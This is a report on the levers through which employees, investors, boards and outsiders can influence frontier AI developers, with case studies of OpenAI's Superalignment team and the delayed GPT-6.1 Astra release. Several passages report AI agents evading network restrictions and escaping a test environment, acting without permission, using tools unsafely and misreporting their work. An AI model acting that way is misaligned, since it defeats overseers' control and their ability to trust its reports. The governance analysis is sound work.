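# Ways to influence frontier AI developers directly: the levers and their trade-offs

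## What makes a lever on an AI developer direct, and who holds which one?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. There are only a handful because almost no other organisation can pay for the computing power, data and specialist labour that a frontier training run requires. Many insiders (employees and board members) and outsiders (everyone else) want these companies to act differently. Some want more caution, while others want less, with faster releases, fewer refusals and more military work. Both camps use the same levers, or ways to change what a frontier developer does, such as taking a job at the company, publishing research, voting shares, suing or lobbying.

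The decisions in dispute include what a developer trains, and in particular whether it pursues a capability that looks dangerous; how it splits limited computing power between making models stronger and making them safer; whether it pauses when a test turns up something bad; when it releases a model and to whom; and how much it tells outsiders about any of this. Stein-Perlman (2023) wrote a longer, explicitly exploratory list for the research group AI Impacts, which includes less obvious decisions such as whether to publish research that advances everyone's capabilities, whether to support outside researchers in alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and whether to agree with other labs to stay away from risky systems.

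A release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue in *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a preprint on who controls the pace of frontier AI. Earlier choices about which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to dismiss as minor may already have determined the outcome, so it is a little misleading that release gets most of the attention. In *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021) divide the life of an AI system into design, testing, putting it into production and running it. They expect press coverage and public pressure to focus on the later phases, because outsiders can see those. Levers that need publicity will therefore tend to take effect late in a system's life.

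Developers have written some of these decisions into safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, counted twelve companies with a framework in December 2025. These include all five developers above, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms. A framework gives outsiders written commitments to hold the company to, but the company can rewrite them where no law or contract backs them.

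### Direct and indirect levers

A direct lever acts on the company or its people, while an indirect lever first influences a third party, such as voters or lawmakers, who then act on the company.

The same person can use both direct and indirect levers. Suppose a researcher finds that a model behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it. She can influence the developer directly by briefing its safety team, who can rerun their tests and argue for a delay. She can also brief a legislator, who may write a testing requirement into a bill. This route is indirect because the legislator must care, a majority must agree, and an agency must enforce the result before anything changes at the company. The direct route is shorter but depends on the developer's willingness to listen, while a law can bind the developer regardless.

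Something close to this happened with facial recognition, according to Cihon, Schuett and Baum. Two researchers at Microsoft and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and later the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), found biases in the software. The ACLU used the findings in a 2018 campaign against Amazon's sales to governments, and afterwards reported that the campaign had failed. Research on these biases also reached lawmakers, and San Francisco banned police use of the technology. In 2020, amid the protests over the killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each stopped selling it to police. Cihon, Schuett and Baum think the research and the failed campaign may have laid the groundwork. That is possible, but because a national protest movement was also under way, it is very hard to say how much difference either route made compared with what would have happened without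 it.

Whether a lever is direct depends on who uses it. A legislator who votes for a bill is acting on the company, while a think tank that wants the bill has to persuade the legislator first. The Institute for Law & AI's literature review *Advanced AI governance* lists the levers each actor holds separately from the pathways by which other actors might influence that actor. A customer who cancels a subscription also uses a direct lever, but one who tries to start a mass boycott has to persuade part of the public. Lawsuits are a borderline case because a court is part of the state. They belong with the direct levers, since a plaintiff with a valid claim does not need to change anyone's politics before filing.

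Legislation is an indirect lever for almost everyone, and anyone who uses it can expect to face the companies' own lobbyists. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues examine the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules meant to govern it to private ends.

### Fifteen levers, or nine kinds of actor

A convenient inventory of levers comes from a blog post of September 2025. Jan Wehner (2025), in *15 Levers to Influence Frontier AI Companies*, sorts them into four groups:

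- **Direct work:** join the company, build something it can use, or collaborate with it.
- **Governance:** regulate it, sue it, or set standards for it.
- **Improving decisions:** convince the people inside with evidence, spread memes among them (ideas catchy enough to travel by themselves), or set the social expectations they feel bound by.
- **Economic:** invest in it, sell to it, buy from it, shape its market by competing with it, change its talent pipeline, or insure it.

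Wehner had thought about the question for one day when writing the post, and expected important gaps in the governance group. Wehner claimed only that each lever is real and did not try to analyse how effective any of them is. Wehner also assumed that companies stay in the lead and governments do not take over development. The list leaves out work that reduces risk without going through a developer, such as making society more resilient.

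Wehner tries to exclude intermediate steps like shaping public opinion, but some of the levers on the list are at least partly indirect. The list includes regulation, although most people who work on regulation are trying to influence a government. Social expectations can work directly, as when an engineer's friends tell her they disapprove of her project, or indirectly, as when a campaign changes what the public thinks of her employer.

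Four years earlier, Cihon, Schuett and Baum had classified similar levers by who uses them. They name nine types of actor. Managers, workers and investors are internal to the corporation. Corporate partners and competitors (one type), industry consortia, nonprofit organisations, the public, the media and governments are external. The paper predates the current generation of chatbots, and its main subjects are Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft. OpenAI appears mainly for releasing its GPT-2 language model in stages in 2019 because it worried about misuse.

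Each scheme covers things the other misses. The 2021 paper lists management first, as perhaps the most important actor, while Wehner writes for outsiders and includes no lever for those already in charge. The 2021 scheme also includes the press, so it can account for a sequence of events that no single lever describes. In 2018 someone, probably a Google worker, leaked the company's role in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to classify drone video. Press reports followed, over 3,000 employees signed an open letter, and Google announced it would leave the project. Wehner mentions leaks only in passing, as one thing an employee might do. But the 2021 scheme puts chip suppliers, cloud providers, business customers, insurers and rivals in a single category, even though they have very different kinds of leverage over a developer. Sorting by actor is more useful to readers who want to know what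 someone in their position can do, while sorting by lever better shows what a company is exposed to.

Cihon and his co-authors call a worker's influence "direct" when her own work shapes an AI system and "indirect" when she persuades management. This report calls both direct, because neither needs a government or the public.

The older survey doesn't measure effectiveness either. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2021), where Baum works, acknowledges this in its post on *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, but adds that some opportunities are clearly more important than others and that management is often especially influential. The institute also corrected an error in the paper, which had said that academic AI researchers publish less than corporate ones. They publish substantially more, though this doesn't affect the paper's scheme. Both lists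 show where someone could try to influence a developer, but neither contains evidence about which attempts work.

### How the levers work, and what they cost

The levers also differ by mechanism. Some people do the work themselves, as when an engineer writes a monitoring tool that gives the company an option it lacked. Others supply information, which can change what decision-makers believe but leaves the decision with them. Still others change incentives by attaching money, staff, reputation or legal liability to one choice over another. Some hold formal authority and can decide the matter or block it without persuading anyone.

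Outsiders have very little of that last kind. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop sit in different hands, with no structure connecting them. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a developer with access close to an employee's. As far as the preprint's authors could see, no laboratory had yet described who outside the company could stop anything. (Three of the four work on tools for the kind of decision review the preprint recommends, so they have an interest in the remedy. The observation is easy enough to check without them.)

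*Access* is what a person can see and use inside a developer, including its models, training data, records and staff. A customer sees the finished product, an invited tester may see a model before release, and an employee may see the training records. The developer usually grants access and can usually take it away.

An evaluator has *independence* when it can reach and publish a judgement without relying on the developer's money, permission or goodwill. It can be independent in one of these ways but not the others. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to NASA, where a separate team, with its own managers and budget, checks the software that astronauts' lives depend on. An AI evaluator funded by a charity would have a separate budget but could still need the developer's consent to publish. A nonprofit that takes money from AI companies has the opposite problem, because it relies on their funding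 even if it can publish without their consent.

*Acceleration risk* is the chance that helping a developer brings dangerous capabilities sooner or intensifies competition. Wehner raises it for both joining and investing in these companies. Safety work can carry this risk too, because a tool that makes an AI agent easier to supervise may also make the agent easier to sell.

The table lists the main levers by mechanism, including a few that are only implicit in Wehner's list, such as employee disclosures and board powers. Safety-washing, which appears in the last column, means using safety work or outside partners to look careful without changing conduct.

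| Lever | Who holds it | Mechanism | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining a developer | Employees, job candidates | Work: shapes systems and projects from inside | Acceleration risk; lost independence |
| Building tools, methods or datasets | Researchers, engineers, entrepreneurs | Work: makes a safer option cheap to adopt | Developers may ignore it, or use it to go faster |
| Testing models with the developer | Outside evaluators | Information: finds problems before release | Independence; safety-washing |
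| Publishing evidence and arguments | Researchers, advisers, forecasters | Information: changes what decision-makers believe | Limited access; nothing obliges anyone to act |
| Disclosing internal facts | Employees | Information: lets outsiders react to a hidden decision | Reprisal against the employee |
| Acting together or refusing to work | Employees, job candidates | Incentives: threatens the supply of scarce staff | Reprisal; cautious people may be the ones who leave |
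| Investing or selling out | Funds, large companies, shareholders | Incentives: puts conditions on capital | Acceleration risk; the sums are very large |
| Supplying chips, cloud capacity or data | Chipmakers, cloud providers, data owners | Incentives: puts conditions on an essential input | The supplier's own revenue |
| Buying or cancelling | Users, businesses, government purchasers | Incentives: rewards or punishes conduct | Most customers are individually too small to matter |
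| Insuring | Insurers | Incentives: ties cover and its price to safety practice | Extreme risks are hard to price |
| Competing | Rival developers | Incentives: makes caution, or speed, pay | Racing |
| Suing | Injured parties, shareholders | Incentives: threatens damages and exposes documents | Time and money; needs a valid legal claim |
| Campaigning | Nonprofits, the public | Incentives: threatens reputation | Can harden opposition inside the company |
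| Setting standards | Standards bodies, consortia | Incentives, and later authority if law adopts the standard | Companies may write rules that suit themselves |
| Managing or sitting on the board | Executives, directors, trustees | Authority: approves, blocks, appoints, dismisses | Exposure to commercial pressure |
| Legislating (indirect for all but lawmakers) | Governments | Authority: creates binding duties | Delay; regulatory capture |

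### When a developer gives way

The incentive levers all obey one rule. A developer gives way when the expected cost of refusing exceeds the cost of complying:

$$p \times L > C$$

Here *p* is the developer's estimate of the chance that the other side will carry out its threat, *L* is what the developer loses if it does, and *C* is the cost of granting the demand. Leverage is the size of the left-hand side relative to the right. For example, suppose a customer's departure would cost a developer $100 million, and the developer thinks there is a one in ten chance that the customer will leave if refused. Refusing then has an expected cost of $10 million, so a demand that costs $5 million to meet should succeed, and one that costs $20 million should fail.

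Strictly, *p* should measure how much complying lowers the chance of the loss. Campaigners who will keep protesting whatever the company does give it no reason to comply.

*L* depends mostly on how easily the developer can replace whoever holds the lever. Cihon, Schuett and Baum wrote in 2021 that workers had influence over management because skilled AI staff were scarce and hard to replace. They warned that this influence could fade as universities trained more people. Developers now increasingly use AI to build AI, which could also weaken it. Bondholders have little say in how a company behaves because the company can borrow from someone else. By contrast, Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them, are very hard to replace. Wehner credits them with over 90% of their markets, and a developer that lost either would have no comparable supplier.

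Customers are a harder case because the two surveys differ on how easily they can switch. Wehner thinks AI products are so alike that switching is easy, which gives customers more leverage. The 2021 paper lists reasons why people stay even when they disapprove: they would have to learn new software, move their data, and leave a service all their friends use. Both are probably right about different products. A business that sends requests to a model through a standard interface can change supplier more easily than someone who has built their work around one assistant.

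A threat has to be credible, and the threatened loss has to be large enough to matter. A chipmaker could cripple a developer by cutting it off, but it would lose a very large customer, and the developer knows this. Regulators also have trouble making threats credible when they never use their powers. FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Even a credible penalty can be too small. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission an unprecedented $5 billion over privacy violations, but its profit that year was nearly $18.5 billion, and Cihon and colleagues remark that the company could see the fine as a cost of doing business.

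The rule is useful only to someone who estimates its inputs in advance, because afterwards any surrender can be explained by saying that *pL* was bigger than *C*, and any refusal by saying that it was smaller. About 6,000 Amazon employees signed a letter asking the company to stop using AI for oil extraction, roughly twice as many as had signed at Google over Project Maven, and Amazon carried on, so the number of signatures can't decide these cases. Applying the rule requires knowing how many signatories at each company would have resigned and what each line of business was worth, and the 2021 paper reports neither.

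Levers that involve no threat can act on the same inequality. A ready-made safeguard lowers *C*, and a convincing test result may raise the developer's estimate of what it stands to lose by going ahead. Formal authority is at most a partial exception. A board can dismiss a chief executive without bargaining with him, but it needs staff and investors to accept the decision. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman in 2023, and he was back within days.

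The cost of complying depends heavily on the demand. Publishing the names of those who can halt a training run would at most embarrass a developer. Pausing a run is a much larger sacrifice, especially for a company with large bills to meet. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Pausing is also harder if rivals keep going, since the company that stops may lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. The preprint therefore proposes that any binding stop on training or release should take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed up to it, as a treaty takes effect after enough countries ratify it. If this works, it lowers *C* for each company that signs, without requiring stronger threats.

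## What can a person change by joining a developer rather than staying outside?

An employee of a frontier developer can seldom stop anything alone, but she can change the options and evidence that the people above her have when they make decisions. For example, she might build a safeguard that wouldn't otherwise exist, or run a test that reveals a problem with a planned release. How much this is worth depends on whether those people act on it. OpenAI's record since 2023 includes a case where they did and one where they mostly didn't.

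### How one employee affects a decision

Suppose an engineer worries that an AI agent in training will get onto the internet. She writes a monitor that checks the agent's actions and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. She then has to persuade the team running the training to switch it on, even though it will use computing power and raise some false alarms. Someone also has to agree to act when the alarm goes off.

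On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got past the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions. Without the monitor, staff might have learned of the breach much later or not at all. But most of the delay came after the alarm, so a clear rule about who may halt a run would probably have saved more time than a faster detector.

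A tester at a developer decides what to measure, and she can press her managers to agree on a passing mark before anyone knows the result. She then runs the model, checks that a failure isn't a fluke, and reports it to someone who can delay the release. Her choice of measure can matter more than anything she does afterwards. For example, an agent that pushes through every obstacle will do well on a test of persistence but may do badly on a test of whether it asks permission first.

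Getting computing power is closer to office politics. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI at the time reassessed each team's computing budget every quarter, and that researchers could request extra "flex" compute between those meetings. A researcher with an ambitious safety experiment therefore had to get it into the quarterly budget or win a flex request, and senior executives could refuse either. Other teams wanted the same chips, so she needed a sponsor those executives listened to.

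Risk reports matter because an executive deciding on a release is unlikely to read thousands of test transcripts. She reads a summary, and whoever writes it chooses which results go on the first page, how to word the uncertainty and whether to recommend a delay. Board members found OpenAI's internal safety reviews of GPT-4 incomplete, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises an 18-month New Yorker investigation. A better report would have told them more, but it couldn't have obliged them to act.

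### Who has formal say

Very few jobs carry the authority to approve or refuse a decision. The chief executive has it, as do the executives who allocate computing power. At OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, these included Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Members of an internal safety board have it over the models they review before release, and directors have it over the whole company. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* suggests the appointment may have been a public relations move, but the board seat gave him a vote that no staff researcher has.

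Everyone else relies on persuasion, backed by the possibility that they will leave. This includes the heads of safety teams, unless the company has given them a written veto.

Formal authority also matters less if someone else controls what reaches the reviewer. In May 2026, Murati testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI about a new model that was due to go before the internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said Sam Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the review. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. Murati now runs a rival company and Musk owns another, so both have competing interests, but she testified under oath. If she is right, people with formal authority over a release could have lost it for that model without anyone overruling them.

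### Superalignment, 2023–2024

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. The company admitted that it had no solution yet, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and board member, led the team with Jan Leike. Leike later wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do this research, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*.

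About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to a fifth. Leadership routinely turned down its flex requests. McGrew delivered the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

The promise was vague enough to make this easy. If the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is counted as 100 units, the team might have expected 20 units a year for four years, or 20 units in total, which is 5 a year. One of Kahn's sources pointed out that the company could even have meant 1 or 2 units a year for three years, with the bulk at the end. According to daily.dev, The New Yorker reported that the team received 1–2%. If that percentage uses the same base, OpenAI could have stayed within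 the letter of its promise until the day it disbanded the team. Before she signs, while the company is still trying to recruit her, a researcher could ask what total her promised share of compute is measured against, when she will receive it, and who can refuse her requests for it.

In November 2023 Sutskever voted with the board to fire Altman. He publicly regretted it when the staff rebelled, left the board when Altman returned, and never went back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team then had more trouble getting computing power, because Sutskever had been the only member with enough political capital to argue for its share. Another source said the problems went back to the start, which would mean that even a co-founder with a board seat couldn't get the team the computing power it needed.

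In May 2024 Sutskever's departure became official and Leike resigned, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024) reports that Leike used his parting message to ask those who stayed to bring about the cultural change the company needed. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by that August, including the co-founder John Schulman and Collin Burns.

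Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and defended a different approach, which put much more weight on testing the models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. The clearest recent success for safety staff at OpenAI came from this kind of testing, which suggests that their defense was more than an excuse.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but decided in late September not to. Internal tests had found that the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, turned to outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

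The same tests showed that GPT-6.1 was less "lazy" than earlier models, or less likely to give up when a task got hard. Someone who had measured only that would have reported an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* attributes the decision to the researchers' findings and says OpenAI will look for the cause of the regression and keep refining the model.

It is hard to tell how much of this any one employee achieved. The press accounts name Jain but nobody who ran the tests, and they describe a company under heavy outside pressure. Over the summer its agents had broken out of a test environment and into another company, Hugging Face. Days before the decision OpenAI had disclosed that its models had accessed US government websites, and the heads of the leading developers were due to meet the president the next day. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI),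 a government body that tests frontier models, had also found that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was more likely than its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. In terms of the inequality in the previous section, all of this raised what OpenAI stood to lose by going ahead. It also had fairly little to lose by holding back, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale.

So it probably took both the tests and the pressure to stop the release. The tests gave OpenAI its only specific reason to hold back this model, but without the pressure, the company might have responded to the same results by releasing it with a warning. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide. The employees who ran the tests couldn't change that, since their findings went to the same company.

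The two cases suggest that safety staff have more influence when their work concerns a product about to ship. A model that deceives users causes trouble with customers within weeks, while the Superalignment team was asking for scarce chips to solve a problem that might arrive years later. But these are only two cases at one company, more than two years apart, and OpenAI had much more reason to worry about its agents in 2026.

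### Are insiders 3 to 100 times more productive?

A 2026 essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, compares what people can accomplish inside and outside a developer. The author first considers a hypothetical developer that shares the safety community's worries and tries to act on them, and guesses that insiders there are 3 to 100 times more productive than outsiders at reducing the risk from the company's own models. Insiders know which safety techniques exist and which ones the company already uses. They also have unpublished data, more computing power, better access to the models, and permission to put a technique into practice. The author concludes that anyone who wants to reduce the risk from that company should probably join it.

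The essay still defends outsiders. Its author thinks the 500 most useful outsiders currently do more good than any single developer or government. Their contribution may shrink from about twice the leading developer's to about half as more of them take jobs inside and insiders get better tools. The author also weights the reasons for valuing outsiders: only 4% for work on well-intentioned developers, 15% for reducing the risk from less careful developers that still employ some safety-minded people, and another 15% for making those developers more reasonable. The author says the numbers are mostly intuition.

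The multiplier applies only if an insider gets the things on the list, and employees often don't. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, notes that access varies within companies and that some employees report having little more than academics do. Members of OpenAI's Superalignment team had the permissions and the inside knowledge, but not the chips. The essay's figure was meant only for a well-intentioned company, which OpenAI appeared to be in July 2023. Someone weighing a job offer usually can't tell from outside whether a company is well-intentioned, so the figure is a poor guide for her.

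There is also a gap between how much a person gets done and how much difference she makes. If she turns the job down, someone else will take it. Let *k* be the insider multiplier, let $d_{in}$ be the share of her work inside that would not have happened without her, and let $d_{out}$ be the same share for her work outside. Joining does more good when

$$k \times d_{in} > d_{out}$$

Suppose the next candidate for the inside job would do 80% as well, so $d_{in}$ is 0.2, while most of her outside project would not happen without her, so $d_{out}$ is 0.8. Joining is then better only if *k* exceeds 4. At the bottom of the essay's range (*k* = 3) she should stay outside, and at the top (*k* = 100) joining is 25 times better. These inputs are invented, but they show that the range alone can't settle the question. She also has to find out who else would take the job and what would happen to her current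 work if she left.

The calculation also counts only one company's risk. Every developer can use a published technique, whereas research done inside one company mostly stays there. The author takes about 20% off the value of inside research for this reason. That discount seems low if several developers would have adopted the work, and about right if most would have ignored it.

### Beliefs and incentives

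The essay divides the labour differently at less careful companies. Insiders are better placed to improve what a company believes, while outsiders are better placed to change its incentives. Pressing a company to change is adversarial. The company can threaten its employees' jobs and shares and has usually bound them to confidentiality, and the public may not trust them to be neutral. Outsiders can talk freely to governments and journalists. The essay gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Developers arguably put more effort into preventing them because outside researchers kept finding them and embarrassing the companies.

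The Superalignment case supports the part about incentives. The team needed OpenAI's leaders to give it chips that other parts of the company wanted. Better arguments about the danger of superintelligence were unlikely to win it those chips, because the leaders had already said in public that superintelligence might be catastrophic and that they couldn't control it.

The division is less clear in practice. AISI is an outsider, but its simulations gave OpenAI new information about its own model. Insiders can also change incentives, as the author concedes, if they have enough standing or can credibly threaten to leave for a competitor. It is probably more useful to compare what each side can see and safely say. For example, an insider can report that an unreleased model lies about its work, while an outsider can say publicly that the company should not release it.

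The author also distinguishes developers by how many safety-minded people they employ. At one kind of company, 10 to 30 such people direct about 3% of the computing power. They are too busy installing safeguards to invent new ones, so outsiders can help by developing techniques on public models and handing them over, or by looking for flaws in the company's safety arguments. The author still thinks joining the 10 to 30 is probably better. At a company with no such people, outsiders have nobody to give their work to. They can warn its leaders directly, take legal action or try to make society more resilient, but the author isn't optimistic about any of these.

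OpenAI's Superalignment team offers a rough check on these numbers, though other OpenAI teams also employed safety researchers. It had about 25 people at the end, well within the range, and received somewhat less than 3% of the computing power, by the New Yorker's figure. Those 25 people were not enough to save the team after its sponsor left, which suggests that the number of safety-minded staff matters less than whether one of them can win an argument about resources. The author also gives no evidence that ten people is a threshold. If the distinction holds at all, the first few safety-minded people at one company will matter more than the thirty-first at another.

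In the forum thread *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked ...*, one commenter called some safety jobs at the leading developers close to ceremonial, because the people in them can't hope to keep up with the rest of the company, and preferred that developers not hire for them at all. This description fits the Superalignment team fairly well, but not the people who tested GPT-6.1.

### Where safety-minded staff come from

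Training programmes can change who is available for these jobs. The best documented is MATS, originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which pays early-career researchers a stipend and pairs them with mentors for about three months. Some mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so fellows meet people who can recommend them for jobs there. MATS says it had trained 446 fellows by early 2026. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 group, and about 120 received offers. It has since begun running three fellowships a year.

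MATS says 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded active AI safety startups. The 80% includes people both inside and outside frontier developers, so it doesn't show how many joined one.

The surveys of alumni are also incomplete. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) covers 72 people, 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes. Of those 72, 78% (about 56 people) described their work as alignment research of some kind. The share among all of the roughly 157 alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't answer worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, the share who said they worked at an AI safety organisation ranged from half to more than 80% across groups, but MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply.

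Some MATS alumni go on to make models more capable. MATS recorded two who described their jobs as pretraining at Anthropic, or pretraining combined with alignment. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns most of its abilities from a vast amount of data. A later section covers whether this kind of work speeds up dangerous AI.

In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 30 credited it with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common answer, but the other three mainly help people get hired. If a fellow takes a job that an equally careful researcher would otherwise have had, the programme has changed who got the job more than what the developer will do. It makes a larger difference if the other candidate wouldn't have cared about safety.

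### What employment does to judgement

A common worry about joining is that an employee gradually comes to believe what suits her employer. She may own shares that rise with the company's success. People who think AI is very dangerous may never apply or may leave early, so her colleagues will tend to be optimists. Her friends work there too, and she can't discuss what she knows with anyone who might disagree.

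There is good evidence that money affects what employees say. When Kahn was reporting, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause, and that the company had never enforced it and was changing the paperwork. But Kahn's sources would speak only anonymously, because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both. This shows that people with critical views kept quiet, but not that owning shares changed their minds.

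The 2024 departures look like a selection effect. Leike had long disagreed with the leadership before he resigned, and Daniel Kokotajlo said he left after gradually losing trust in it. When such people leave, the average view among the remaining employees becomes more favourable to the company even if nobody changes their mind. Those who left are also a selected group, so their accounts can't be taken to represent what most employees thought.

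Publication rules can shape which questions people ask. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and that most of the feedback from outside the research team was about appearances. Researchers who expected a refusal had little reason to start the project. A former OpenAI researcher said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides. Both sources were anonymous and described one company, but the effect seems plausible, and it may leave executives without evidence on a danger because nobody has studied it.

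Groupthink is harder to blame on employment, because outsiders belong to much the same community. An article in the newsletter Transformer describes safety researchers at companies, nonprofits and funders who live near one another, work together and sometimes marry. Transformer's own main funder, Coefficient Giving, is part of that network and pays for much of the field's work. The article also quotes researchers who think the community's worries make it prone to see "rogue" behaviour in AI systems where there may be none. If they are right, someone who stays outside a developer may avoid being too optimistic about AI but become too ready to see danger in it.

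The LessWrong essay also raises concerns about these pressures, but its author knows of no egregious example of them distorting beliefs inside a developer. A convincing test would record people's estimates of the risk before they joined and again some years later, then compare the changes with those among people who had turned down similar offers. The evidence above comes from interviews and resignations, which can't distinguish people changing their minds from changes in who works there.

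Insiders have information that outsiders lack. For ten months, outsiders could only trust OpenAI's promise of computing power to one of its teams, while the team could see its own budget. Outsiders would also have needed OpenAI's permission to run the same tests on GPT-6.1 as insiders did. An insider may therefore have good reason to be more confident than an outsider.

But inside knowledge can make people worse at listening. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger that people with top-secret clearances start to ask what an adviser would think if he knew what they know, and eventually stop learning from anyone without a clearance. Listeners can reasonably trust insiders more on facts than on overall judgements, and most when the facts embarrass their employer. Kahn's sources, for example, had nothing obvious to gain by reporting that their team lacked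 chips.

### A past job can disqualify someone later

Some of the most important work outside a developer, such as testing models for a government, requires people whom all sides accept as neutral. The essay suggests that even a former job at a developer might rule someone out, and Burns's experience shows how this can happen. He had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and in April 2026 he was in line to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's hub for testing advanced AI models.

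Accounts of what happened next differ slightly. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still joining, and an official said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, citing The Hill, says the White House pushed Burns out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* gives the same reason.

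Christiano had also worked at OpenAI, but he became head of safety at the same government centre before joining the OpenAI Foundation's board. So the damage to a person's neutrality depends a good deal on which company she worked for and who is in power when she applies. She can't know who will be in power when she takes the company job. Working at a developer is also one of the few ways to learn how frontier models are built, which a government tester needs to know.

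## What happens when employees act together or resign in protest?

A developer can usually replace one employee who objects to a decision, but it would struggle to replace fifty at once. In 2026 staff at the leading developers published open letters, organised in private chats and, in one widely reported case, resigned. Within days of that resignation, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development. The companies had several other reasons to change their position that summer, so the timing alone doesn't show that the staff caused the change.

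### Why one objector has so little leverage

The best AI researchers are in very short supply. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for them pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, similarly argues that companies fear their staff in general will decide they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to retain and hire people.

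An employee who resigns alone has little leverage compared with a group, because the work a company loses grows much faster than the number of people who leave. Suppose a team has 40 specialists and the company can recruit four more each quarter. The company would need about three weeks to replace one person and 15 months to replace 20 who resigned together. Counting the time each post stands empty, the team would lose less than one person-month of work after one resignation and about 158 person-months after 20, or 210 times as much.

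An employee considering a protest doesn't know where her colleagues stand. Suppose each of 100 researchers would sign a protest letter if she could be sure that 30 others would sign too. If each waits for the others, nobody signs, and managers may conclude that the staff don't object. Organisers can avoid this by collecting names privately and publishing the letter only once enough people have signed.

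None of this favours caution in particular. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave en masse in November 2023, they wanted Sam Altman back.

### Protests over military work

The usual precedent is Google's exit from Project Maven after its staff protested in 2018. The company also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025. The staff who had won the pledge had no way to enforce it.

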